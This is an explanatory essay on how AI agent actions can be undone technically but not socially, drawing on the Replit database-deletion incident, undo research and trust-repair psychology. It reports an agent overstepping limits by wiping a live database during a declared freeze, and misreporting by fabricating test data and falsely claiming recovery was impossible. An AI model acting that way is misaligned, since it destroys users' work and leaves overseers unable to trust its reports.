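# Actions an AI agent can undo technically but not socially

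## What undoing an action restores and what it leaves in place

An AI agent takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages, booking meetings or changing databases, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. Agents make mistakes, and the companies that build them usually provide some way to undo their actions. Undoing an action returns the software to an earlier state, but it doesn't reverse the effects on people who saw the action or acted on it. They may trust the agent less, remember a message that has been deleted from every mailbox, or count on a promise that the agent had no authority to make. Social irreversibility means that such effects on people persist after the software has been restored.

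Computer scientists have studied how to undo actions in software for decades and have supplied most of the vocabulary. Evidence on how people respond comes mainly from research on trust repair, which means anything done after a breach of trust to make people's beliefs and intentions towards the offender more positive.

### The Replit incident

Replit lets people build applications by describing them in ordinary language, while an AI agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent more than a week building an app on Replit and posted about it as he went, enthusiastically at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. By then he had run up $607.70 in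 charges on top of a $25 monthly plan.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing. A file of standing instructions in the project also told the agent to make no change without permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. On 18 July Lemkin reported that the agent had run a database command anyway and wiped the live ("production") database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. When asked to account for itself, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on finding the database apparently empty, but such an explanation, generated by a language model, is weak evidence about the cause. A more ordinary explanation has better support. Replit at the time used a single database for previews, tests and live use, and no mechanism enforced the freeze, which existed only as words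 in a conversation.

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He posted about it within about a day of the first report, and a Replit spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, confirmed it to IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, adding that the agent had "hallucinated" that recovery was impossible. TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts.

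Masad responded publicly on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable", announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

Lemkin famously wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* places the remark at the point when he believed no rollback existed. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a successful recovery. The posts that clearly follow the recovery are mixed. On 19 July he went back to work on Replit and asked for better guardrails. On 20 July he became more critical because the agent broke another code freeze within seconds of his complaining that nobody could enforce one. The same day he greeted Masad's announcement with "Mega improvements - love it!" Two days later, in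 posts that SFist (2025) reproduces, he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design", and that he was no longer a fan of the company but would keep using the app, partly because he already knew it. He did keep using it, and SaaStr later published his account of building more than ten live applications with such tools and presenting the results at Replit.

The records came back, but Lemkin's trust in the tool did not return to what it had been on 17 July. He kept using it, but now advised that anyone using agents must know exactly what data they can touch. The deletion does not explain all of this change, because the agent had also fabricated test results and 4,000 fictional people, and the second broken freeze came after the recovery. The stakes were also lower than the headlines implied, since heise online's *Artificial intelligence* relays Lemkin's remark that the data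 were real but the app was a demo. One man's posts over a week can show that restoring data does not by itself restore trust, but not how much trust is usually lost in such cases.

### Rollback, soft deletion and compensating actions

Rollback returns a system to a state recorded before an action. Replit calls these recorded states checkpoints and saves them at milestones in the work. It says each checkpoint includes the project's files and configuration, the database, the conversation with the agent, and the agent's memory of the project. The user can return the project to a chosen checkpoint, but this leaves the development database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. Restoring the live database requires a separate procedure called a point-in-time restore. Replit keeps the history needed for that procedure for 7 days on one plan and 28 days on others, so even technical reversal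 is possible only for a limited time.

Soft deletion achieves a similar result more simply. The software marks a record as deleted and hides it but keeps the data, as a desktop computer's recycle bin does. Removing the mark restores the record, until a retention period ends and the software permanently erases the data. CJ Combs, a consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, built a similar system for a client in the cleaning business. A second agent collects new records in a temporary buffer, so that an employee can reverse the damage if the first agent overwrites a good record.

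Both techniques work only if they can reach everything the action affected. They can't reverse a bank transfer, because the money is now in someone else's account. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" tool for agents, made this point to IT Brew about transfers and about any action outside a company's own systems. The remaining option is a compensating action, a second action meant to offset one that can't be erased, such as a refund or a published correction.

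The idea took its standard form in database research. In an ordinary database transaction, either every step takes effect or none does, and the database may have to lock the data involved until the last step is done. A long transaction can therefore hold up other users' transactions. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, which other users' transactions may interleave with. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or it runs compensating transactions "to amend a partial execution".

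A compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, amends the earlier action without reversing all its effects. Suppose a travel site books a flight and then a hotel, but finds no car available. It cancels both bookings, and the airline gets its seat back. But in the few minutes before the cancellation, another traveller may have found the flight full and bought a ticket elsewhere. The cancellation does nothing for that traveller, who made the decision because of a booking that the records now treat as cancelled.

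Replit's checkpoints show a smaller version of the same asymmetry. Neon, whose databases underlie the feature, explains that a rollback resets the agent to what it knew at the chosen checkpoint. After a complete rollback, the user still remembers the error, the argument about it and the false assurance that recovery was impossible, while the agent's working memory holds none of it. This may be sensible engineering, since a stale memory would mislead the agent about the restored files. But the user cannot assume that the agent has learned from the episode, which is one of the things people look for when deciding whether to trust it again.

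### Trust, reputation and a definition of social irreversibility

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to others because we expect good intentions or conduct from them. Giving an agent write access to a live database is an example. Researchers usually trace trust to three beliefs about the other party: that they have the skill for the task (ability), that they wish us well (benevolence), and that they keep to principles we accept, especially honesty (integrity). People form these beliefs about agents and the companies behind them, and act on those beliefs, so trust can be damaged whether or not software is capable of benevolence or integrity. People may attribute a breach to a lack of skill (a competence violation) or to dishonesty or unacceptable principles (an integrity violation). The Replit incident could be read either way, since Lemkin wrote of lying and the company wrote of hallucination.

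The reputation of an agent or a company is what people believe about it from other people's reports, and most of those people have never dealt with it themselves. A rollback is less able to restore reputation than a single user's trust, because the reports are in places that neither the user nor the company controls. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor that does not represent the organisation's official view, attributes "permanent data loss" to the event, although the data was recovered. The summary in the AI Incident Database is more careful, noting that the agent's false claim delayed recovery, but it also records "significant data loss and user distrust". Reputations consist largely of stories that somebody had a reason to repeat, as other vendors do in this case. Superblocks' *Is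 Replit Safe in 2026?* (2026), a marketing page from another software vendor, was still using the deletion as its concrete example of danger thirteen months later.

We can divide the world at any moment into two parts, S and X. S is the state of the system: every file, record and setting that a snapshot could capture. X is the state of the people concerned, which includes what they believe (and so how far they trust the agent and those behind it), what others have promised them, and what they have since done. An agent's action takes the world from (S₀, X₀) to (S₁, X₁). An inverse operation, such as a rollback, takes S₁ back to S₀, but it can't return X to X₀, and by then X has changed further, to some X₂.

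Let X* be what X would have been at that same moment if the agent had never acted. Social irreversibility is any difference between X₂ and X* that remains after S returns to S₀. The comparison must be with X* rather than X₀ because people often change their minds and make plans for unrelated reasons, and those changes should not be attributed to the agent's error. The irreversibility is hidden when a technical check that tests only whether S can return to S₀ would rate the action as reversible.

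The undo that takes X₁ to X₂ is itself an event that people can observe, and it can make matters better or worse. In Lemkin's case, the rollback did both. He learned that the records were safe, which removed the reason for whatever part of his anger came from believing them lost. But the successful recovery also proved that the agent's statement about recovery had been false. If the rollback had failed, that statement might have passed for accurate. Even when an undo is uneventful, people who notice it learn that something needed undoing. Replit's documentation advises users to tell their collaborators about rollbacks for a related practical reason, since colleagues who find yesterday's work missing will draw their own conclusions.

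Social irreversibility should be treated as a matter of degree. Every action that anybody notices changes some belief, so a definition that counted all such changes equally would be too broad to be useful. A better measure is how much the change that remains after an undo affects what people do, and for how long. A colleague who notices that a calendar entry vanished and reappeared will do nothing differently because of it, but a customer who moves an account to a competitor has changed in a way that matters for years.

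A second complication is that X* is not always the better state. Before the incident, Lemkin was putting money and effort into a tool that could write to the live database even when it was only doing development work. His later caution came from a bad week, but it was justified, and restoring his earlier confidence would have restored a mistake. "Irreversible" in this sense means that a change lasts, whether or not anyone should want to reverse it.

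### An e-mail server with an undo button

Engineers were working on what an undo restores and what it loses long before AI agents existed. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) presents an e-mail server that lets its administrator undo mistakes across the whole system. In one motivating example, an administrator misconfigures a spam filter, and legitimate mail disappears until somebody finds the fault. Restoring a backup would bring back the old configuration but erase every message that arrived and every change users made since the backup. The system avoids that loss by keeping a separate record of what users did.

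The record comes from a proxy, a program that sits between the users and the mail server. The proxy intercepts each request that changes something or shows something to a user, and logs it as what Brown and Patterson call a verb. A verb stores the intent of the request ("delete the message with this identifier") rather than its effect on the disk, which a faulty server may have gotten wrong. Thirteen verbs covered the commonly used e-mail functions. An undo then has three steps.

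1. Rewind. The system restores a snapshot of everything stored on the server, from the operating system up, taken before the trouble began.
2. Repair. The administrator fixes the fault. The design sets no limit on what the fix may be, because the worst problems tend to be ones that nobody foresaw.
3. Replay. The system runs the logged verbs again on the repaired server. Mail that the bad filter had swallowed now arrives, and users' own filing and deleting happens a second time.

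In a test with 10,000 simulated mailboxes, rewinding took just under ten minutes, and replay ran at about 1.3 times the peak rate of the original requests.

Replay can produce a past different from the one users lived through. For example, the repaired filter may now block a message that a user read that morning. For every verb that shows output to a user, the log holds a copy or fingerprint of that output. After replaying the verb, the undo manager compares the new output with the old. If a message or folder that the user had seen is missing or altered, the comparison fails and a compensation procedure starts. The procedure can ignore the discrepancy, soften it (by recreating a missing folder, say) or explain it. For mailboxes, Brown and Patterson mostly chose to explain it, with a new message in the user's mailbox that apologises for the inconsistency, describes it and gives the reason.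 The system keeps changes to things that no user had seen without notifying anyone, since those changes are the benefits of the repair.

Replay can change the information on which a user based a decision. If a user deleted a message because of what it said, and the message reads differently after replay, the deletion may no longer make sense. The software cannot determine whether it does, so it cancels the deletion, informs the user and lets them decide. Failed deliveries raise the same problem with outsiders. When the faulty server has rejected a message and the sender has received the final failure notice, replay must not deliver the message, because the sender may already have telephoned or written to someone else. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final notice, typically for four hours, and meanwhile told the sender that delivery had failed but that the server would keep trying.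 During those hours the administrator can still fix the fault before anyone acts on the rejection.

In the terms used above, the log of outputs roughly lists the places where S has leaked into X. Older log-based recovery systems refused to roll back past the point where information had escaped to the outside world. Brown and Patterson allowed such rollbacks but then had to provide explanations. If the outside observer is another computer, engineers can sometimes rewind that computer too, but they cannot return a human reader to an earlier state.

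Brown and Patterson expected users to accept altered mailboxes if given a sufficient reason, and pointed to virus filters that already replaced suspect messages with a placeholder. But their experiments measured speed and storage, not how well the explanations work, and they left trials with human participants to later work. Their boundary is also approximate. It is based on what the server sent to a mail program, so a message that was fetched but never opened counts as seen, and a spoken conversation about a message is not logged. They chose not to attempt the hardest case, unsending e-mail that has gone out over the Internet.

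### Three test cases

Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake at three in the morning and restores it a minute later, before any person or program has looked for it. S is back where it was. Nobody's beliefs, expectations or plans differ from what they would have been, so there is no social remainder and the action is reversible in both senses. But if an overnight job read the folder during that minute and sent a customer a report with a section missing, the customer's view of the report belongs to X, and restoring the file does not change it. A social remainder could also appear later, if somebody reads the activity log next month and concludes that the agent deletes things at night, but X has not changed until that happens.

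A system may be able to delete every copy of a message after its recipient has read it, but as the software engineer Vanlightly writes in *Remediation*, an e-mail that the wrong person has read "can't be unread". How much remains depends on what the message did. A wrong meeting time leaves a small false belief that a second message can correct. A discount offer leaves the customer expecting the discount, and they may already have bought something because of it. An insult or a confidential salary figure leaves knowledge that no later message can remove. The recipient may also notice the deletion, which many mail and chat programs make visible, and wonder why someone wanted the message back.

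In the third case, there is no damage to repair. An agent with broad access opens a folder of private medical or personnel records, reads them and closes the folder. S₁ equals S₀ apart from a line in an access log, so the action passes a check for technical reversibility without any undo. Yet when the people in those records find out, they may trust the agent's operator less, stop confiding in the organisation or ask for their data back, and the agent has no operation to reverse. The 2003 e-mail design already covered this kind of action. Brown and Patterson define a verb as an event that changes state or *externalizes* it, meaning that it exposes state to an outside observer, so even fetching a message is recorded in the timeline. Many simple safety rules for agents instead treat reading as harmless and writing as risky.

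The same case shows that social irreversibility tracks an action's lasting effects on what people think, expect and do, and does not measure whether the action was permissible. If no one ever learns that the agent read the folder, and nothing the agent later does reflects what it read, then X₂ equals X* and the action is not socially irreversible. Most people would still say that the agent's operator had wronged the people whose information was in the folder.

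### How it differs from data loss and downtime

Data loss is a failure to return S to S₀. Vanlightly describes a user who was trying out Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, and asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded, and each attempt to move a file then destroyed it. When the user asked for the files back, they could not be recovered. The harm was technical and permanent, and by Vanlightly's account it fell on one person who had only been experimenting. In the Replit case, the data was recovered in full, but the user was more cautious afterward and the incident remained on the company's public record. Technical and social harm can each occur without the other, so even a good backup policy protects against only the technical kind.

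Downtime covers the losses between the damage and the repair, such as idle staff, missed orders and hours spent on recovery. Those hours can't be recovered, but that is true of all spent time. Downtime is different from the harm that remains after the repair. Suppose one shop's website is offline for four hours on a date the shop announced a month earlier, and another's is offline for four hours because an agent ignored an instruction. Both shops could lose the same sales, but only the second shop's owner has reason to think differently about the agent the following week. The two kinds of harm overlap when people make decisions during the outage. If a customer signs a contract with a rival that afternoon, the missing revenue is part of the downtime, but the contract is a lasting harm because it still binds the customer after the site returns.

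Accounts of the Replit incident tend to blur the distinction between lost data, lost time and lost trust. According to heise online, Lemkin lost about 100 hours of working time, whereas SaaStr's own account says only that the deletion came after more than 100 hours of work, which leaves open how much of that work was saved by restoring the database. In either case, a refund can compensate for lost hours, but not obviously for the conclusion that agents are untrustworthy by design. These losses can also affect one another. SaaStr writes that the agent's false statement about the rollback nearly prevented the recovery, since a user who believed it would have had no reason to try. The checkpoint existed throughout, so for a short while recovery depended on whether Lemkin still believed the agent.

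## Failures of skill and failures of honesty

People who learn that an agent has deleted their data want to know why, as well as whether they can get it back. If they blame a clumsy command, they will probably watch the next few commands more closely. If they conclude that the agent disregarded an instruction or lied about the outcome, they have reason to doubt everything else it has reported. A rollback may recover the same records in both cases, but how much trust remains damaged depends largely on which explanation people accept. Psychologists have a fairly well-developed account of why.

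### Why one lie can outweigh many honest acts

The account goes back to Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer, social psychologists who in 1979 published a model of how observers infer a person's traits from single acts. They proposed that people make assumptions about the range of behaviour each trait allows. For example, people assume that a highly skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but that an unskilled person can only perform badly. Observers therefore infer skill when someone succeeds at something difficult, but infer much less from a failure, since skilled people fail too. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* (2017), a psychology experiment that extends the model, illustrates it with basketball, where one slam dunk proves that a player can dunk but one miss proves very little.

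People make the opposite assumptions about honesty. They expect an honest person to avoid dishonesty in every situation, and a dishonest person to lie or tell the truth depending on which is more useful. A truthful statement is therefore weak evidence of honesty, because a liar would also tell the truth when there was nothing to gain by lying or when somebody was checking. Observers treat a lie as strong evidence of dishonesty because they think that only a dishonest person would tell one. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compare a batter, who is still considered skilled after one home run despite later strikeouts, with an embezzler, who is considered dishonest after one theft despite years of good conduct.

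Observers judge loyalty much as they judge honesty, but they are more forgiving about kindness. They can attribute an unkind remark to a bad mood or provocation, so they wait for several before concluding that someone is unkind. On this model, a false report from an agent should damage trust much more than a curt reply, even if both annoy the user equally at the time.

Later experiments have shown that the model applies more narrowly. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017), in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, asked people in Italy and the United States how often someone with a moderate trait would act out of character. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly, the reverse of the pattern for extreme traits. They seem to allow ordinarily decent people some small lapses, such as leaving out information.

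Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017) did not reproduce the asymmetry in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*. Participants read about eight fictional neighbours, one everyday act at a time, and adjusted a rating from 0 to 100 after each act. In the warmth experiment, neighbours who were mostly warm gained about 19 points over ten acts and those who were mostly cold lost about 22, a difference that could easily be chance. Gains and losses were similar in the competence experiment, at about 18 and 20 points.

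This is weaker evidence against Reeder and Brewer's model than it seems. Warmth in these experiments included helpfulness and friendliness as well as honesty, and the competent acts (remembering a shopping list, winning at Trivial Pursuit) did not require exceptional ability. Still, it would be prudent to apply the model only to plain lies and real feats of skill, which excludes much of what agents do.

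### The candidate with the wrong tax return

From this model, Kim and colleagues predicted that apology would work better for competence violations and denial for integrity violations. They define an apology as acknowledging both responsibility and regret, so it confirms guilt but also signals that the person means to do better. A denial contests guilt and offers no change, since the denier claims that nothing needs changing. Admitting a competence violation does little harm, because observers infer little from one failure and can believe that the person will improve. If the person admits an integrity violation, however, observers conclude that they are dishonest and give little weight to any promise of future honesty.

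To test this they filmed actors in a job interview for a senior tax accountant, and asked 200 students (63 undergraduates and 137 graduate business students) to take the part of the manager who would hire and supervise the applicant. During the interview the recruiter mentions hearing from the applicant's former employer that she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In half of the films she allegedly did this because she did not know the tax code well enough, and in the other half she allegedly did it deliberately. She then either accepts responsibility, apologises and promises that it won't happen again, or denies the charge and blames office politics at her old firm. Each participant saw one of the four films, chosen at random, and the films were otherwise identical.

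In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation lowered the applicant's perceived integrity even before the applicant replied. On a seven-point scale, ratings fell from 5.32 to 3.51 when the applicant was accused of ignorance and from 5.11 to 2.14 when accused of deliberate misfiling.

In the main study, participants rated the applicant's competence and integrity, their willingness to put themselves at risk by relying on her, how likely they were to hire her, and how much responsibility they would give her. The predicted interaction, in which the better response depends on the type of charge, appeared in the ratings of integrity, hiring and job responsibilities. For job responsibilities, it came entirely from the deliberate-misfiling films, where denial scored 3.55 and apology 3.08. Both responses scored 3.04 when the charge was ignorance.

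The other two measures showed no such interaction. Ratings of competence depended on the charge and hardly at all on the response. They were about 4.5 when the charge was ignorance and about 5.7 when it was deceit. Willingness to risk, the measure closest to trust, was between 3.28 and 3.65 in all four groups. Kim and colleagues also found that the effects on hiring and responsibilities disappeared once they controlled for perceived integrity. The applicant's reply seems to have worked by changing how honest people thought she was, even when the charge was about her knowledge.

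Study 2 repeated the experiment with 444 students, who also read a memo after the film. The memo said that the state accountancy board had investigated and found the applicant either guilty or innocent. The average integrity and hiring ratings from both studies are below, on scales from 1 to 7 where higher is better for the applicant.

| | Charge of ignorance, apology | Charge of ignorance, denial | Charge of deceit, apology | Charge of deceit, denial |
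|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (hearsay only), integrity | 5.32 | 4.27 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Study 1 (hearsay only), hiring | 4.56 | 4.22 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Study 2, found guilty, integrity | 4.60 | 2.62 | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Study 2, found guilty, hiring | 4.21 | 2.85 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Study 2, found innocent, integrity | 5.34 | 5.07 | 3.39 | 5.30 |
| Study 2, found innocent, hiring | 5.20 | 5.31 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

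The effect of the response again depended on the charge, this time on every measure except competence. The verdict also mattered a great deal. On all five measures, participants trusted the applicant more if her reply had matched the board's finding, so she lost trust by apologizing if she was later cleared or by denying the charge if she was later found guilty.

Two comparisons in the guilty rows bear directly on agents. Lying about deliberate misfiling didn't lower an applicant's integrity rating, because it was already near the bottom, but it made participants much less willing to hire her (2.82 against 4.07). An applicant who had only been ignorant of the tax code but denied the error scored 2.62 on integrity, practically the same as the 2.63 for one who had misfiled deliberately and apologised. The board's ruling may have contributed to the 2.62, since it used the word "malfeasance"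 whatever the charge, but participants who read the same ruling and heard the ignorant applicant apologise rated her at 4.60.

The participants were students judging a stranger on film, so the results are weak evidence about long working relationships. Kim and colleagues compared the main study with the pilot and noted that, after either response, ratings were well above their level just after the accusation but generally still below their starting level.

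### Denial when there is a log

Denying accusations of dishonesty would be a bad lesson for AI agents to take from this. In Study 1 the charge was hearsay and nobody in the film had evidence either way, but an agent's actions usually leave a log of the command, the time and often the conversation that led up to it. If an agent, or the company behind it, denies an action that a customer can look up, the relevant result is the guilty condition of Study 2, where denial brought no advantage on integrity and a large loss on hiring. The Replit agent falsely claimed that recovery was impossible, and about a day later the data was recovered with a button.

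A study of corporate scandal appears to point the other way. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017), 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read newspaper articles about Renergi, a fictitious Swedish energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the allegations were unproven and the supposed recipients denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. Two days later in the story, the company either confessed and apologised or denied everything.

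Fuoli and colleagues expected denial to work better when the evidence was weak and apology to work better when it was strong. They were right about weak evidence, where denial scored higher on all their measures (3.59 against 2.44 on integrity, again out of 7). But denial still scored higher on integrity (3.16 against 2.43) and benevolence (3.11 against 2.79) when the evidence was strong, in the form of hidden-camera footage. The two responses did not differ reliably on ability or on willingness to rely on the company.

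The footage was less conclusive than it sounds, though. Participants rated the strength of the strong evidence at 4.84 out of 7, and Fuoli and colleagues suggest that a flat, confident denial kept some credibility for that reason. They add that Swedes place unusual trust in their courts, so participants may have assumed that a guilty company would not dare to lie. No verdict followed, and participants gave their ratings straight after reading. The experiment therefore concerns the first days of a dispute, when the facts are still open, whereas the log of a deleted database can settle the facts within minutes. Even the successful denials did not produce much trust. Their integrity score of 3.16 is below the middle of the scale.

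People also do not reliably trust a denial more than an apology when the charge concerns integrity. In *Denial and Empathy* (2019), 240 American students imagined confronting a boss whose misconduct had cost them a promotion or had cost the whole department its bonuses. Denial had no overall advantage over apology on either measure of trust. It did better when the boss also expressed sympathy, and there was borderline evidence that it did better when the harm was personal. Average integrity ratings were around 2 out of 7, so trust was low even where denial did better.

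A log can prove that the agent ran the command an hour after the user had forbidden changes, but it usually cannot prove whether the agent failed to apply the instruction or overrode it. An operator can therefore admit the act in full and still dispute which kind of failure it was, and most of the argument after an agent incident is about this question.

### How many good acts it takes

A calculation shows why the classification matters so much for recovery. Suppose a user puts the odds that an agent is reliable rather than unreliable at 9 to 1. By Bayes's rule, each new observation multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing it if the agent is reliable, divided by the chance of seeing it if the agent is unreliable.

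If a skilled agent errs on 10% of tasks and an unskilled one on 40%, one error multiplies the odds that an agent is skilled by 0.1/0.4, so odds of 9:1 fall to 2.25:1. Each later success multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Three successes bring the odds to about 7.6:1, and a fourth takes them past 9:1.

For honesty, suppose an honest agent gives a false report 1% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time. One lie multiplies the odds that the agent is honest by 0.01/0.2, which lowers them from 9 to 0.45, so the user now thinks the agent is probably dishonest. Each honest report multiplies the odds by only 0.99/0.8, about 1.24, so it takes fifteen honest reports to get back to 9.

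The figure of fifteen depends on the assumption that dishonest agents keep lying at their usual rate. If the user checks every report and a dishonest agent behaves well when checked, the rate of honest conduct might be 0.99 for an honest agent and 0.98 for a dishonest one. Each honest report then multiplies the odds that the agent is honest by about 1.01.

| What happened | Odds after it | Effect of each good act | Good acts needed to return to 9 to 1 |
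|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 2.25 | × 1.5 | 4 |
| One lie, later reports unwatched | 0.45 | × 1.24 | 15 |
| One lie, later reports watched | 0.45 | × 1.01 | 296 |

The natural response to an agent's lie is to supervise it more closely. This protects the user from the next lie, but it also makes the agent's good behaviour much less informative.

The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of agent, that the user knows how often each fails, that one act doesn't influence the next, and that the user notices every lie and can always tell it from a mistake. If the user catches only half of all lies, the user needs thirty honest-looking reports instead of fifteen, because some of them may be unnoticed lies.

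The model also assumes that the agent stays the same, which is probably its weakest assumption for software. A company can replace the agent's underlying model or rewrite its instructions overnight. A user who believes the change fixed the problem has reason to treat the agent as a new one, without waiting for fifteen honest reports. But an unannounced update can also make a long good record worthless.

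The figures for skill don't fully reproduce Reeder and Brewer's asymmetry either. With error rates of 10% and 40%, an error still shifts the odds that an agent is skilled more than a success does. Their claim is about difficult feats. If skilled agents succeed at a task half the time and unskilled ones once in a hundred attempts, a failure roughly halves those odds and a success multiplies them by fifty.

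A failure of skill can damage trust more than a lie if the task is very easy. Suppose that a skilled agent makes a certain elementary blunder once in a thousand tasks and an unskilled one once in ten. One such blunder divides the odds that the agent is skilled by a hundred, and the user needs to see 45 successes to restore them, three times as many as after the lie. Wiping a live database during a declared freeze is arguably a blunder of this kind. The damage depends on how much more often an unreliable agent would do the thing than a reliable one, and that ratio is usually, but not always, higher for lies.

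A lie can also make ordinary errors harder to recover from, because users often learn that a task succeeded only from the agent's own report. Suppose, pessimistically, that a dishonest agent reports success whatever happens. After the lie in the example, the user gives the agent about a 31% chance of being honest. One reported success then multiplies the odds that it is skilled by about 1.1, whereas a success the user had checked would multiply them by 1.5. An unbroken run of reported successes, however long, never multiplies the odds by more than about 1.2 in total, because a dishonest agent would produce the same run. The user therefore has to check the work independently, though they presumably used an agent to avoid that effort.

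### Whether people read character into machines

In the experiments on apology and denial described so far, the accused was a person or a company. An agent has no reputation to protect and arguably no intentions, so people might treat all its failures as malfunctions. If they did, the distinction between skill and honesty would matter much less.

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 students, nearly all Dutch, in a computer game that simulated military reconnaissance. Each student followed a partner who carried an explosives sensor and chose the route. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. Early in the mission, the partner avoided a hazard. After the partner's next instruction, a harmless but startling explosion went off a few metres ahead, and the partner then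 explained what had gone wrong.

Every student played two missions, one with each explanation. In one, the partner admitted failing to advise correctly and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, the partner said it had deliberately taken the quickest route because time was short. In both, the partner acknowledged that the student had been in danger. Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

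| | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error, benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error, integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice, ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice, benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice, integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner explained the hazard as an error, all three ratings recovered, benevolence and integrity almost completely and ability only in part. When the partner explained it as a choice, ability recovered somewhat, integrity did not change, and benevolence fell further. Kox and colleagues had expected that admitting a weak sensor would limit how far the ability rating recovered, but it didn't, perhaps because the admission worked as a kind of apology. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

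The pattern was the same for the human and the robot, which is some evidence that people read priorities, if not exactly character, into machines. But the comparison between human and robot is weaker than the one between explanations. Only 22 students had each kind of partner, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Both partners were also figures on a screen with a few lines of recorded speech, and the students rated the human as only slightly more human-like than the robot (2.7 against 2.2 out of 5).

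Kox and colleagues report that César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In one study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from a group onto fewer people, participants blamed humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it. Kox and colleagues also discuss Alarcon and colleagues (2024), who found that people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of integrity or benevolence.

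If Hidalgo is right, undoing an agent's mistake should repair more trust than undoing the same mistake by a person, because a rollback improves the outcome but doesn't change the intention. The reconnaissance game gives a reason to doubt that only outcomes matter. The explosion was equally harmless under both explanations, but the robot's benevolence rating ended at 3.8 when it had made an error and 2.7 when it had made a choice.

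People may not categorize machines' failures quite as they categorize each other's. Zhang (2021) collected 743 observations in an online experiment on technical failures by robots and found differences in where participants drew the line between competence and integrity. Kox and colleagues note that the evidence on how a robot should respond is also inconsistent. Some studies with robots have found, as Kim and colleagues did, that denial works better after integrity violations and apology works better after failures of ability, while others have found the opposite.

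So it seems reasonable to expect people to distinguish an agent's mistakes from its apparent choices, but the difference may not be the same size as in human cases. People may well read more character into software agents than into the robot in the game, because software agents write fluent first-person explanations of their conduct, and a phrase like "I panicked" sounds like a confession.

### Wrong commands, ignored instructions and false reports

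A wrong command is the easiest agent failure to attribute to a lack of skill. For example, the Gemini CLI agent kept moving files into a folder it had failed to create, when a careful programmer would have checked that the folder existed. People can regard this as an error even when everything is lost, and the results of the reconnaissance game suggest that a frank explanation would help. How far the user's trust falls should depend on how basic the mistake was.

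An agent that ignores an explicit instruction is harder to classify. The instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was processing, or the agent may not have recognised a command as a change. Both would be failures of skill. But the agent may also have processed the instruction and given more weight to finishing the task, which is close to the choice explanation in Kox and colleagues' experiment. Users would then have reason to doubt that the agent gives their interests the priority they expected, and improving its technical ability would not remove that doubt.

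People used to working with human colleagues will tend to see defiance here. An employee who goes ahead after eleven warnings in capital letters has almost certainly understood them. That inference is much less safe with a language model, because repeating an instruction does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

A fabricated report damages trust more than any of these other failures, because users rely on reports to find out about them. Companies usually call false output hallucination, which treats it as a failure of skill. That may well be accurate, since a language model can produce a false sentence without aiming to deceive. But an agent that reports passing tests when the tests failed misleads its user whether or not it meant to.

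A user can check whether an agent's false reports make its work look better or worse than it is. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes make it look worse. If the false reports nearly always make it look better, the user should trust the agent's favorable reports less, even without knowing why the pattern exists.

The same act can fall into any of these categories. Kim and colleagues relied on this in their design, making the applicant's tax return wrong by the same amount whether she was ignorant or dishonest. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) similarly had a robot break a promise during a competitive game and varied how they framed the breach.

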